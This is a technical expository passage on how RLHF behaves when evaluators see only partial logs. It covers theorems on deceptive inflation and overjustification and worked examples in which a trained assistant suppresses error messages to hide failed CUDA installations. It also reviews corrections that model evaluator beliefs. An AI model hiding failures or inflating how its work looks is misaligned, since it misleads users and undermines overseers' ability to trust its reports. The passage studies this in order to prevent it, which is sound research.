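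The proof is short:

1. For any run, subtracting the underestimation error from the overestimation error gives $E^+(s) - E^-(s) = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. At most one of the errors is above zero, and whichever it is equals the size of the gap.
2. Averaging over the runs of any policy gives $\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$.
3. By assumption $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ and is truly worse, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$.
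4. By step 2, $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ is also larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. This requires a larger $\bar E^+$, a smaller $\bar E^-$, or both.
5. If $\bar E^+$ is larger, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If $\bar E^-$ is smaller, it meets the definition of overjustification, because it is also truly worse.

Steps 3 to 5 assume only that one policy looks better than another but is worse. The argument therefore also covers a half-trained assistant that has not reached the maximum of $J_{\text{obs}}$, provided it already looks better than the best policy. The argument does not depend on RLHF either, which only explains why a system would end up maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$. Emmons told Filan that he expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan added that the AI need not be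 pursuing that goal, since people who pick whichever system looks best to them would get the same result.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how much harm they do. An overestimated policy can also still be the right one. Suppose two commands have returns of 10 and 8 and leave the same log, which the user values at 9. If the command worth 10 often ends in a visible disaster instead, the best choice may be the one worth 8. RLHF would choose it too, and the user would overestimate it by 1 without losing anything. Lang and colleagues construct examples of all four combinations, in which a good or bad policy looks better or worse than it is.

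### Hiding a failed installation

Their Example A is the CUDA installation. The user may dislike a hidden failure more than an open one, so hiding carries an extra penalty $r \geq 0$, and a run with a hidden failure has a return of $-4 - r$. Let $p_{\text{hide}}$ be the probability that the user gives to a hidden failure when the log confirms the drivers and then goes silent. The user values that log at

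$$(1 - p_{\text{hide}}) \cdot 1 + p_{\text{hide}} \cdot (-4 - r) = 1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r).$$

If the assistant did hide a failure, the user overestimates the run by

$$1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) - (-4 - r) = (1 - p_{\text{hide}})(5 + r).$$

We can read this as the probability the user assigns to the innocent explanation, multiplied by how much better that explanation would have been.

When does hiding pay? The ordinary and quiet commands produce equally good results, as far as the user can tell, whenever the installation succeeds. After a failure, the ordinary command leaves an error message, which the user values at −4, and the quiet command leaves silence. Hiding therefore scores higher when $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r) > -4$, or

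$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

At $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, and at $r = 5$ it is 50%. The threshold does not depend on the chance of a successful installation. If $r = 0$, any doubt makes the quiet command score higher, though the user then loses nothing by it.

The table shows what happens when the installation succeeds half the time, $r = 1$ and $p_{\text{hide}} = ½$.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True average return $J$ | How good it looks $J_{\text{obs}}$ | Mean overestimate | Mean underestimate |
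|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary CUDA command | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet CUDA command | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The ordinary command is best for the user, but RLHF selects the quiet one, an example of deceptive inflation. The user already thinks a silent log is as likely as not to hide a failure. But the trained assistant always tries to install CUDA, so every silent log hides a failure. A user who knew the policy would take that into account, but this user can't because of their belief map.

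A more suspicious user would solve the problem here, because RLHF selects the ordinary command when $p_{\text{hide}}$ is above 83%. But more suspicion does not help when CUDA's chance of installing is below one third. The assistant should then stop after installing the drivers, and no value of $p_{\text{hide}}$ leads RLHF to that policy. Stopping always leaves the silent log, while the quiet command leaves either the same log or a visible success, so the quiet command always looks better to the user.

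Suppose the chance of success is 10%, with $r = 1$ and a very suspicious user at $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$. Stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4. The quiet command looks like −2.86. The ordinary command looks like −2.5, which is its true value, and RLHF selects it. The assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, in plain view, because the user would otherwise suspect it of having failed in secret. This is overjustification, and the user loses 3.5 points per job compared with stopping. With a less suspicious user, below the 83% threshold, RLHF would select the quiet command instead, which is also a failure.

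Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation. They fixed the chance of success at one half and varied $r$ and $p_{\text{hide}}$. A simulated user followed the choice formula exactly, and a reward model learned from that user's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct runs. The best policy under the learned rewards switched from the quiet command to the ordinary one exactly at the derived threshold. This confirms the derivation but is not evidence about people, because the simulated user was built to satisfy the assumptions.

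The same incentive can apply to events that the assistant did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, a run starts in one of several states, two of which look alike to the evaluator. Suppose one of these is bad (reward −5) and the other good (reward 1), and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. From the bad state, the policy can pass through the good state on its way to the end, for a return of −5 + 0.9 = −4.1, but the extra step shows the evaluator that the run began in the bad state. Going straight to the end has a return of −5 and leaves the same record as a run that began in the good state. If the evaluator thinks the two starts equally likely, they value this record at −2, the average of −5 and 1. RLHF therefore selects the direct route, which hides the bad start but has a true return 0.9 lower.

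### Paying to show a success

Example B reverses what the log shows. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as not trying. The assistant can also use a `--verbose` flag, which prints a long record the user would rather not see. A working NumPy adds 5 to the return, a failure subtracts 1, and the verbose record of a success subtracts $r$. Let $p_{\text{default}}$ be the probability the user assigns to a success without `--verbose` when the log shows nothing about NumPy.

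Suppose again that installations succeed half the time and $r = 1$. Compared with installing Python alone, the true average gain is 2 with default logging, 1.5 with verbose logging, and 0 for not trying. Default logging is best, but RLHF never selects it because its successes look exactly like not trying and its failures look worse.

The assistant therefore chooses between not trying and verbose logging. Not trying appears to gain $5p_{\text{default}}$, while verbose logging appears to gain its true value of 1.5. If $p_{\text{default}}$ is above 0.3, the assistant skips NumPy and benefits from the user's optimism. Below 0.3, it uses the verbose flag to prove a success that the user would have preferred to accept without proof. For a general success probability $p$, the threshold is $\frac{1}{5}\big(p(6 - r) - 1\big)$.

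In the simulations, the switch again came close to the predicted point, except in four cases where the formula predicted no attempt but the trained policy used verbose logging. This may be because the reward model scored a run by adding up a number for each state, while the derivation allows any number for a whole run. In Example B, no set of state rewards adds up to $G_{\text{obs}}$, because the difference in value between silence and an error would have to be the same with and without Python, but the user is optimistic about silence only once Python is there. In Example A, the user is equally suspicious in both situations, so suitable state rewards exist.

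Example B also shows that the definitions can cover more than their names suggest, since a policy can count as overjustifying without giving the user any evidence. At $p_{\text{default}} = 0.9$, the assistant that skips NumPy exhibits deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates it by 4.5. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the user underestimates successful installations by 0.25 on average under the best policy, while an assistant that installs nothing leaves no successes to underestimate.

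### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the policy's own probabilities to fit the recorded comparisons. It never explicitly computes $G_{\text{obs}}$, so it might seem to avoid the problem.

Fitting a policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does, doesn't remove the problem, because the problem comes from the comparisons themselves and the policy still implies a reward function. Lang and colleagues argue this for inverse preference learning, a more general method that includes DPO as a special case. Earlier work had proved that this method converges to a policy that maximises an implicit reward, and that this reward matches the person's judgements as closely as possible. If the person judged from logs, the return that best matches their judgements is $G_{\text{obs}}$. The policy therefore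 maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, and the theorem applies as before.

### Real people do not follow the formula

An obvious objection is that nobody computes expected returns and then errs at exactly the rate the sigmoid gives. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews how real preferences depart from the formula. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example when a different feature stands out in each comparison. No return function can produce such a cycle. Different annotators also want different things. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues against using one fixed $\beta$ for all comparisons, and proposes a lower value where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement. The formula may also describe people better after instruction. In experiments, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that teaching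 people a particular preference model moved their preferences towards it.

Besides defending the formula as a generous assumption, Lang and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the assistant can take one of three actions, *a*, *b* or *c*. The evaluator can recognise the outcome of *a*, but the outcomes of *b* and *c* look the same. The user wants *c*, which occasionally misfires and ends in the same state as *a*. Whatever rule the evaluator uses to choose between observations, RLHF gives the outcomes of *b* and *c* the same score. If that score is higher than the score for *a*, the best policy under the learned reward is *b*, because it never misfires. If it is lower, the best policy is *a*. The evaluator therefore cannot make RLHF favour *c*, even by answering strategically.

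This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes that a better account of human choice would be enough. It gives weaker support to the expectation that real people will make things at least as bad, because a person's quirks could offset their mistaken beliefs in a particular case. For example, someone with an unreasonable dislike of silent logs would choose much as a user with a high $p_{\text{hide}}$ does, which leads to the right policy in the first version of Example A.

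The model also assumes that the evaluator holds a probability for every possible run, but nobody does this for logs with thousands of lines. Lang and colleagues suggest that people form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the software works. This makes $B$ hard to measure, which is a serious problem for a learner that tries to correct for it.

### Can there be deception without intent?

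The other common objection is to the word "deceptive". The definition refers to the evaluator's errors and the policy's score, not to what the AI knows or is trying to do. Emmons discussed an extreme case with Filan in which a robot opens a refrigerator door and the person watching somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It would be odd to accuse the robot of lying.

Emmons replied that the team had deliberately left the AI's internal processes out of the definition. They started from a plain-English account of deception by Park and colleagues, which defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the rise in $J_{\text{obs}}$ represents the pursuit. He thinks the definition fits ordinary usage best when the policy results from optimisation. If opening the refrigerator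 earns the robot more approval, training will make it do so more often, and the behaviour then persists because of the false belief. Training would not select for a one-off misunderstanding in this way.

Other researchers include intent in their accounts of deception. Lang and colleagues cite work that defines deception in causal models of games and requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes "deceptive reinforcement learning", in which designers give an agent the explicit objective of misleading an observer. The assistant in Example A has no such objective. It could have learned by trial and error to suppress error messages, without representing the user's beliefs.

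The distinction makes no difference to the user whose installation failed, and the behavioural definition seems better for measuring the harm done by a training method. It can also be applied without knowing what the AI intends. But intent matters for predicting what the AI will do next. If the developers removed the quiet command, an assistant that had only learned a habit would go back to leaving error messages until it learned another trick through further training. An assistant that understood how its logs affect the user could look for a substitute straight away, even though both assistants had identical values of $\bar E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ before the command was removed.

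## Correcting for what the evaluator believes

The failures so far came from a learner built on the assumption that the user had seen the whole run. A learner with an accurate model of how the user reads a log might be able to infer what the user wants from their choices.

This works perfectly in an easy case. Emmons gave Filan the example of a person who thinks the world is red whenever they see blue, and the reverse, perhaps because a screen setting has swapped the colours. When they choose blue, an ordinary RLHF learner concludes that they like blue, but a learner that knows their belief map concludes that they like red. Their mistakes then do no harm, even though they are wrong every time.

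### What the choices can reveal

Lang and colleagues work out the limits of this idea. Suppose the learner knows the belief map $B$ and the Boltzmann formula exactly, and has unlimited comparisons. It can then invert the sigmoid to get the differences between the values the user assigns to different logs. The learner therefore knows $B \cdot G$ up to a constant, and has to solve for the return function $G$.

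Whether it can is a question of linear algebra. We can write $B$ as a matrix with a row for each log and a column for each run, and $G$ as a column of numbers. Two sets of return functions matter:

- The kernel of $B$, written $\ker B$, contains every $G'$ for which $B \cdot G' = 0$. Adding such a $G'$ to the true returns changes nothing about how the user values any log, so it changes none of their choices.
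- The image of $\Gamma$, written $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. ($\Gamma$ is the matrix that adds up the discounted state rewards along each run.) The learner can rule out anything outside this set.

Theorem 5.2 combines them. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all of the user's choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

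where $c$ is a constant. Lang and colleagues call the set $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine $G$ up to a constant, which is all that the learner needs to find the best policy. An evaluator who sees everything is a special case, because $B$ is then the identity matrix and its kernel is zero.

Unlike potential shaping, an element of the ambiguity changes the returns themselves, so it can change which policy is best.

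This theorem allows random logs, unlike the one about deceptive inflation and overjustification. But its basic form requires the learner to know which log the user read.

### Two outcomes behind one log

Suppose the assistant has installed the drivers, and one of three things happens next. It stops (return 1), it tries the quiet CUDA command and fails (return −4), or CUDA works (return 11). The log confirms a working CUDA but is silent in the other two cases, and the user reads silence as an 80% chance that the assistant stopped and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. To keep things simple, let each outcome have its own final state with its own reward. Every combination of returns is then possible, and only the kernel of $B$ matters. The user's valuations of the two logs are

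$$B \cdot G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -4 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The learner infers that a confirmed CUDA is worth 11 points more than silence. But returns of (0, 0, 11) or (−3, 12, 11) would lead to the same valuations as the true returns, because they differ from the true returns by multiples of (1, −4, 0), which $B$ maps to zero (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0).

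These alternatives lead to very different behaviour. If CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop, which is worth 1, rather than use the quiet command, which averages −2.5. A learner that settled on (0, 0, 11) would value stopping at 0 and the quiet command at 1.1, so it would choose the command. A learner that settled on (−3, 12, 11) would score a hidden failure at 12 and a working CUDA at 11. That is worse than ordinary RLHF, which scores them at 0 and 11. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average return that the user believes in. Modelling the user's beliefs correctly therefore does not guarantee an improvement.

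More comparisons of the same logs would not help. Now suppose the log also shows how long the job took. After a short silent job, the user puts 90% on "stopped" and 10% on "failed", and after a long one they put 30% and 70%. Then

$$B \cdot G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -4 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -2.5 \\ 11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

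The user values the short job 3 points above the long one and gives it a 0.6 lower probability of hidden failure, so stopping must be 3 / 0.6 = 5 points better than a hidden failure. Substituting that into the first row gives 1 for stopping and −4 for failing. The learner has recovered the true returns even though the user is never sure what happened on a silent job. The user's probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as the learner knows them.

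The extra evidence only helps if it changes what the user believes. A user who ignored the timing and split every silent log 80/20 would give the matrix two identical rows, leaving the learner with the same ambiguity as before. As Emmons explained to Filan, the learner needs feedback on bundles of outcomes in different proportions, and it can't separate two outcomes that always appear in the same ratio. He distinguished two bottlenecks, the sensors and the beliefs that people form from them. A better learner can work back through the sensors to the beliefs, but the ambiguity remains if those beliefs aren't varied enough.

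The assistant could also get varied feedback by sometimes stopping to ask whether the user would rather it did nothing or tried and failed. Emmons thought that a learner that models beliefs could use the answer in all its later runs. An ordinary RLHF learner has no mechanism for doing this, because it only looks for the runs that earned the best feedback. Filan suggested that such a learner might ask the question, ignore the answer, and do whatever was easiest among the actions that look the same to the user.

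### Testing the correction

The requirement that returns come from state rewards can also remove ambiguity, as it does completely in Example B. The log there doesn't record a successful NumPy installation, so the user cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or was never attempted. But the user can tell whether an error message follows a Python installation, and the difference in value between a run where it does and a run where it doesn't is the value of Python alone. The learner can subtract this from the value the user gives the silent log. If the result is 4.5 points and the user is 90% confident that silence means success, a working NumPy must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points.

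The correction works less well in Example A, the CUDA installation. When CUDA works, the log looks the same whether the assistant used the ordinary or the quiet command, so the feedback determines only an average of the two returns. Both returns are actually 11, but if the user thinks the two commands are equally likely, returns of 1 for the ordinary command and 21 for the quiet one fit the feedback just as well. A learner that inferred those returns would hide errors.

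Lang and colleagues tested the correction on both examples. They built the simulated user's true belief map into the training objective, learned a reward model from the user's choice probabilities, and computed the best policy under that model. They compared the result with ordinary RLHF in four settings.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Best for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: CUDA works 50% of the time, user puts 50% on a hidden failure | Quiet command | Quiet command | Ordinary command |
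| A: CUDA works 10% of the time, user puts 90% on a hidden failure | Ordinary command | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| B: user puts 90% on a silent success | Skip NumPy | Default logging | Default logging |
| B: user puts 10% on a silent success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. The theory explains the failure in the first row and the two successes in Example B, where there is no ambiguity. For the second row, it predicts that ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. These results are therefore a proof of concept in two toy problems, with a learner that had an exact model of the user's beliefs.

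The second row also shows why ratings would be a poor test of whether such a correction had worked. The user in that setting is so suspicious of silence that a visible attempt looks better to them than stopping, so a company that judged the two systems by user satisfaction would keep the wrong one.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Nobody knows a real person's belief map exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where the learner's version is off by a small amount, at most $\rho$. If there is no ambiguity, and the learner picks the returns that best match the user's valuations, the error in those returns satisfies

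$$\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert \le \rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q,$$

where $Q$ is a polynomial of degree 5 in two quantities that depend on $B$ and $\Gamma$. Halving the error in the assumed beliefs therefore halves the bound. There is a corresponding limit on how much return the resulting policy can lose.

The factor $Q$ can be large, however, because one of the two quantities in it grows when $B$ is close to having ambiguity. In the timing example, a learner that assumes 35% instead of 30% for "stopped" after a long job infers returns of about 1.05 and −4.41 instead of 1 and −4, which hardly matters. But suppose the job's length barely affects the user, who puts 81% on "stopped" after a short job and 79% after a long one. The user values the two logs at 0.05 and −0.05. A learner that assumes 80% instead of 79% for the long job infers that stopping is 10 points better than a hidden failure,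 twice the true gap. If it assumes 82%, an error of three percentage points, it infers that a hidden failure is 10 points *better* than stopping.

### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré replace beliefs about complete runs with beliefs about *features*, higher-level properties that the evaluator cares about. A run $s$ has a list of true feature strengths $\lambda(s)$, and an observation $o$ leads the evaluator to believe in a list $\epsilon(o)$. Both the true return and the evaluator's rating add up the same rewards $R$, one for each feature:

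$$G(s) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda(s)_\omega\, R_\omega, \qquad \text{rating}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon(o)_\omega\, R_\omega.$$

A *human belief model* consists of the features, the two functions $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and any restrictions on what $R$ could be. The main theory assumes that evaluators can report ratings directly as numbers, and an appendix covers choices between observations.

This version also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands some of it. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer rates blocks of code, and the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid block contains a vulnerability that the reviewer misses, so its true features are (1, 0, 0, 1) but the reviewer believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any block, their feelings about vulnerabilities can't be inferred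 from their ratings, and a return function that rewards the AI for creating vulnerabilities would fit those ratings perfectly.

Suppose a reviewer rates a block of code at 3 because they missed a vulnerability in it. The learner can correct for this if the reviewer notices a vulnerability in just one other block. If the reviewer rates ordinary valid code at 3 and this second block, otherwise the same, at −2, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can then mark down the first block from 3 to −2, provided it knows that the block contains a vulnerability and that the reviewer missed it. The method therefore suits situations where the AI is better than its evaluators at spotting problems, but the evaluators still recognise some of those problems when they are obvious.

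The remaining ambiguity consists of the return functions produced by permitted rewards that never affect a rating. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if there is no such ambiguity. A model is complete, for example, if the true features of every possible run are a weighted combination of feature lists that the evaluator has believed at some point. Restricting $R$ can also help. In the paper's example, the evaluator looks from below at a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a button, so the hand can seem to be over the button when it isn't. Ambiguity remains if every arrangement of hand and button can have its own reward, but it disappears if we assume that rotating or reflecting the scene makes no difference to the evaluator and that only pressing can earn a reward.

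This still assumes that we know the evaluator's features, which nobody has written down, so the paper relaxes the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if, for every reward in the second, some reward in the first produces both the same returns and the same ratings. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's true model, any reward in it that fits the ratings gives the right return function, so we would not need to know the true model.

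A broad enough feature set will probably cover most people's features, but the covering model always has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Adding features to be safe therefore makes completeness harder to achieve, and evaluators may have to rate more varied examples.

To build a covering model, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to represent both what happened in a run and what the evaluator believes about it. They are hopeful partly because sparse autoencoders can translate a language model's internal activations linearly into features that people can interpret. Such a linear translation is sufficient for covering if it gives the evaluator's true features from the model's representation of the run, and their believed features from its representation of the observation. The second condition seems harder to meet, since a representation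 that captures vulnerabilities well may not capture which ones a tired reviewer would overlook. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Evaluators also have beliefs about what the AI will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer a clip of the cliff road. If the car is less skilful than they expect, training it on this preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

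Their preference model puts this expectation into the formula. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that the evaluator imagines the AI following. The advantage $A^{\pi_b}(x, a)$ of an action $a$ in state $x$ is the expected gain from taking that action once and then following $\pi_b$, compared with following $\pi_b$ from the start. The evaluator prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t \in 1} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(x_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in 2} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(x_t, a_t)\Big]\Big).$$

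An earlier model, based on regret, has the same form but assumes that the evaluator imagines perfect behaviour.

What should evaluators imagine? Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal as whatever belief leads, through the evaluator's comparisons, to the best policy that training on those pairs could produce. This may differ both from perfect behaviour and from what the AI does now. They then bound the cost of missing the ideal. If the evaluator's estimate of one action's value in one state is off by $\delta$, the trained policy's average return falls by at most

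$$\frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 points could lead to a loss of up to 20. The proof assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy that is consistent with all of them, so it shows how errors can build up but doesn't predict what will happen in large models.

Results from a simulation are more mixed. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid towards a goal worth 200, past two cliff squares worth −200. The researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often a simulated evaluator assumed it did. When the agent never acted at random, an evaluator who correctly assumed this produced an average return of 7.92, against 1.71 to 3.49 for evaluators who assumed some randomness. The correct assumption was also best when the agent acted at random 30% or 50% of the time, though by smaller margins (−3.70 against −4.07 for the next best at 30%,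 and −7.36 against −8.18 at 50%). At 10%, however, assuming no randomness gave 3.11 and the correct assumption only 1.47.

They also ran a study with people, using clips from a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers analysed 46 from each group, using only the answers participants gave with extremely high confidence.

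The groups differed (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), although the effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. GPT-4's scoring of the participants' written comments suggests that the crash video did lower viewers' opinion of the car. But a crash video might also make people care more about caution in general, so the study can't fully separate a change in belief from a change in what people want.

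The result is a warning for a learner that relies on a known belief map, because a short video may be enough to change how people rate identical clips. It also suggests improving the evaluator's beliefs instead of modelling them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the AI's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of comparisons.

### Where a model of beliefs could come from

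The most direct way to get the belief map is to write it down. For a user who reasons by Bayes' rule, the hardest part to specify is which policies they think the assistant might be following, because this varies between people and, as the driving study suggests, may change with what they have just watched.

A second option is to learn the map from data. Lang and colleagues suggest training a generative model of $B$. In the software example, researchers could show people silent logs and ask how likely they think a failure is. For longer logs, the researchers could ask about features instead, as in Lang and Forré's version.

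The third source is what people do. In the earlier example, a user had reason to run a clean-up tool whenever they put the chance of a hidden failure above 10%. If we know the costs, we can learn something about the user's belief by seeing them run the tool that we might not learn from a rating. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) develop a general method of this kind for neuroscience. They assume that an animal acts as well as possible given its internal model of the world, which may be wrong, and infer both that model and the animal's rewards.

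Their method has two stages:

1. They train a neural network to act optimally for a whole family of internal models and rewards, by giving it the parameters $\theta$ of the model as an extra input.
2. They record an agent's actions and search for the $\theta$ that makes those actions most probable. Nobody can record what the agent privately saw or believed, so the method averages over many simulated possibilities.

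In the test task, "catching fireflies", a target blinks briefly somewhere on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to that spot, using only noisy visual cues about its own speed. From 500 attempts, the method recovered parameters close to the true ones. But the agent was simulated, and it was rational according to its internal model, as the method assumes. A person who forgets things, or who gets bored and stops trying, breaks that assumption.

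### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All three sources need some assumption about how beliefs and wants combine, and a user's choices can't fully test it. Suppose a user values a silent log at 0. They may think a hidden failure has a 20% chance and is worth −4, as before, or that it has a 10% chance and is worth −9, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0. The same problem affects the Boltzmann formula. Choices can't distinguish someone who usually picks the better option from someone with the opposite wants who usually picks the worse one, because replacing both $G$ with $-G$ and $\beta$ with $-\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

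In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the problem is general. Without further assumptions, nobody can learn from a person's behaviour both what they want and how they choose. Summarising Armstrong's work in his essay *Policy Alignment* (2018), the alignment researcher Abram Demski writes that we can attribute any values to people if we allow the right kind of irrationality, and that preferring simpler explanations doesn't seem to help. He adds that the problem arises even with perfectly rational agents, because we can often offset a lower probability with a stronger preference without changing any decision.

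The corrections can still be useful. People know a lot about each other that no dataset of comparisons contains, and according to Demski, Armstrong was optimistic that such knowledge would make it possible to infer values. For example, few of us would think that a user who avoids failed installations likes them. But a learner has to get this knowledge from a source other than the comparisons, and an error in it can go unnoticed because the learner may still fit every recorded choice perfectly.

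### Asking the AI what it knows

In the software example, the assistant already knows whether CUDA failed. If the user could ask it and trust the answer, they would rate runs almost as if they had seen everything, and nobody would need to model their beliefs about silent logs. Getting trustworthy answers is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano and others set out in 2021 and Lang and colleagues called unsolved in 2024.

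Developers could train the assistant to answer questions and reward answers that people judge correct. But when a failure is hidden, people can judge the answer only from the log, so "The installation probably stopped after the drivers" would earn a better score than the truth. Even if developers train only on questions whose answers they have checked, the assistant could learn to report what happened or to report what a person with the available evidence would conclude, and both rules would fit the data equally well. The two rules give different answers when a failure is hidden, which is when the user needs help.

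Lang and colleagues point out that with this approach, developers would no longer need the human's belief map, but they would have to query a machine learning model's beliefs and translate its concepts into human ones. As a more modest alternative, they mention mixing ratings based on logs, which are easier to collect, with a smaller number based on full inspection.

### Whose beliefs should guide the AI?

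Suppose all of this succeeds, and the assistant has separated what the user wants from what the user believes. It seems natural to keep the wants and discard the beliefs, since the assistant knows more. *Policy Alignment* argues against doing this automatically. Let $U_H$ be the human's utility function, a measure of how good they consider each outcome, and let $e$ be what the AI knows. Demski compares two rules for choosing an action $a$:

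$$\text{value learning:}\quad \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{P_{AI}}\big[U_H \mid \text{the AI does } a \text{ when it knows } e\big],$$

$$\text{policy alignment:}\quad \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_{P_H}\big[U_H \mid \text{the AI does } a \text{ when it knows } e\big].$$

The first rule takes the average using the AI's probabilities, and the second uses the human's. The second has a practical advantage because the AI doesn't have to separate the human's wants from their beliefs, which it can't do from behaviour alone.

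Policy alignment and maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$ both rely on the user's beliefs, but they use them differently. Under $J_{\text{obs}}$, the user judges a finished run from its log, so hiding a failure improves the score. Under policy alignment, the user's beliefs apply to the choice of action. In the first version of Example A, a user who understands that the quiet command fails half the time and hides the failure expects 3 points from that command and 3.5 from the ordinary one, whatever the log will look like afterwards. Lang and colleagues make the related point that if a user knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal the true average return even if the user observed nothing.

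Demski's main example is a plan that the AI expects to go very well and the humans expect to go very badly, with no time to settle who is right. The AI carries out the plan if it uses its own beliefs, but not if it uses the humans' beliefs, because the humans wouldn't want it to.

One objection is that human beliefs are often worse than the AI's. A commenter on the essay argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money. Demski replied that it depends on what the owner thinks of the AI's judgement. If the owner considers the AI reliable about lottery tickets, they will approve of a policy of buying tickets when it is confident, and the AI will buy one. If they think the AI tends to be wrong about lottery tickets, they have no reason to want it to buy one.

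That answer seems right for an AI whose reliability we cannot yet check, but an owner who wrongly distrusts the AI will lose the prize. The AI also still needs its own beliefs to estimate what the human believes and wants. Demski accepts that policy alignment can go wrong if that estimate is bad, but thinks the danger is smaller, because an AI that knows people would strongly object to a plan will not carry it out.

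## The human who acts on what they see

A user usually reads an installation log for a reason, such as deciding whether to run something that needs the software. The passive model leaves this decision out, even when the learner corrects for the user's beliefs. If we drop the condition *no later action*, the log affects what the user does as well as how they rate the assistant, so a good assistant has to treat information differently.

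Emmons and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable assistance game, or POAG. In the AXRP interview, Emmons said that earlier work on RLHF had gone somewhat out of order by studying one algorithm for the alignment problem before studying the problem itself. A POAG describes the problem, so we can ask what an assistant would do if it shared the user's goals and played as well as possible.

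### The game

A POAG is an assistance game in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of the state. It has these parts:

- The world has a state $s_t$ at each step. The human takes an action $h_t$, the assistant takes an action $a_t$, and $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next state.
- The human then observes $o^H_{t+1}$ and the assistant observes $o^A_{t+1}$, with probability $O(o^H_{t+1}, o^A_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, h_t, a_t)$.
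- Both receive the reward $R(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$.
- A distribution $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ gives the chances of each starting state and each $\theta$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

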